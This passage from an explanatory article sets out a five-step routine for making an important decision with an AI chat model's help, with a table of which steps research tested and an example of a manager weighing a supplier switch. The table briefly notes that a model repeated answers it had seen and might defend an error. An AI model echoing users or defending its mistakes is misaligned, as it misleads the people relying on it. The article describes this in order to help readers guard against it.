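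The evidence from the puzzle experiment with pay and feedback is clearer, because participants overrode more wrong answers and fewer right ones. But an organisation can't copy the experiment's method when nobody knows the right answer.

### A sequence for a consequential decision

A person making an important decision can combine the most promising of these ideas. In the table, "tested" means an experiment tried something close to the step, and "inferred" means the support for the step comes from related findings.

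| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down your view, your reasons and your confidence before opening the chat | Tested, with mixed results | Working alone first led to better essays when people had time, but doctors did about as well in either order |
| 2. Ask for the best case for each option without revealing your view | Inferred | Reading a debate helped people correct errors, and the model in the doctors' trial tended to repeat answers it had seen |
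| 3. List the facts and assumptions on which the choice turns | Inferred | Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance |
| 4. Check those facts outside the chat | Inferred | A contract or a phone call can expose an error that the model would repeat or defend |
| 5. Record what changed in your view, and why | Untested | A change with no new fact behind it may reflect only a persuasive reply |

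Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and combining the steps may not add their benefits together. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, using two kinds of question together worked no better than using one. The sequence also takes time, so it makes sense for a supplier contract but not for an order of printer paper. Someone with only ten minutes may do better by starting with the model, as people under time pressure did in the essay experiment.

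The manager might first write, "Change supplier, 75% sure, mainly because it saves €30,000 a year." She then asks the model for the case for each option and finds that the choice depends on the price of the moulds and the reason for last year's late deliveries. The new supplier quotes €15,000 for the moulds, and the order dates show that her own firm ordered too late both times. She might then write, "Now 55% sure. The first-year saving is half what I thought, and the late deliveries were our fault." If her only reason for being less sure were that the case for staying was well argued, she would have reason to return to her first answer until she found a fact that counted against it.
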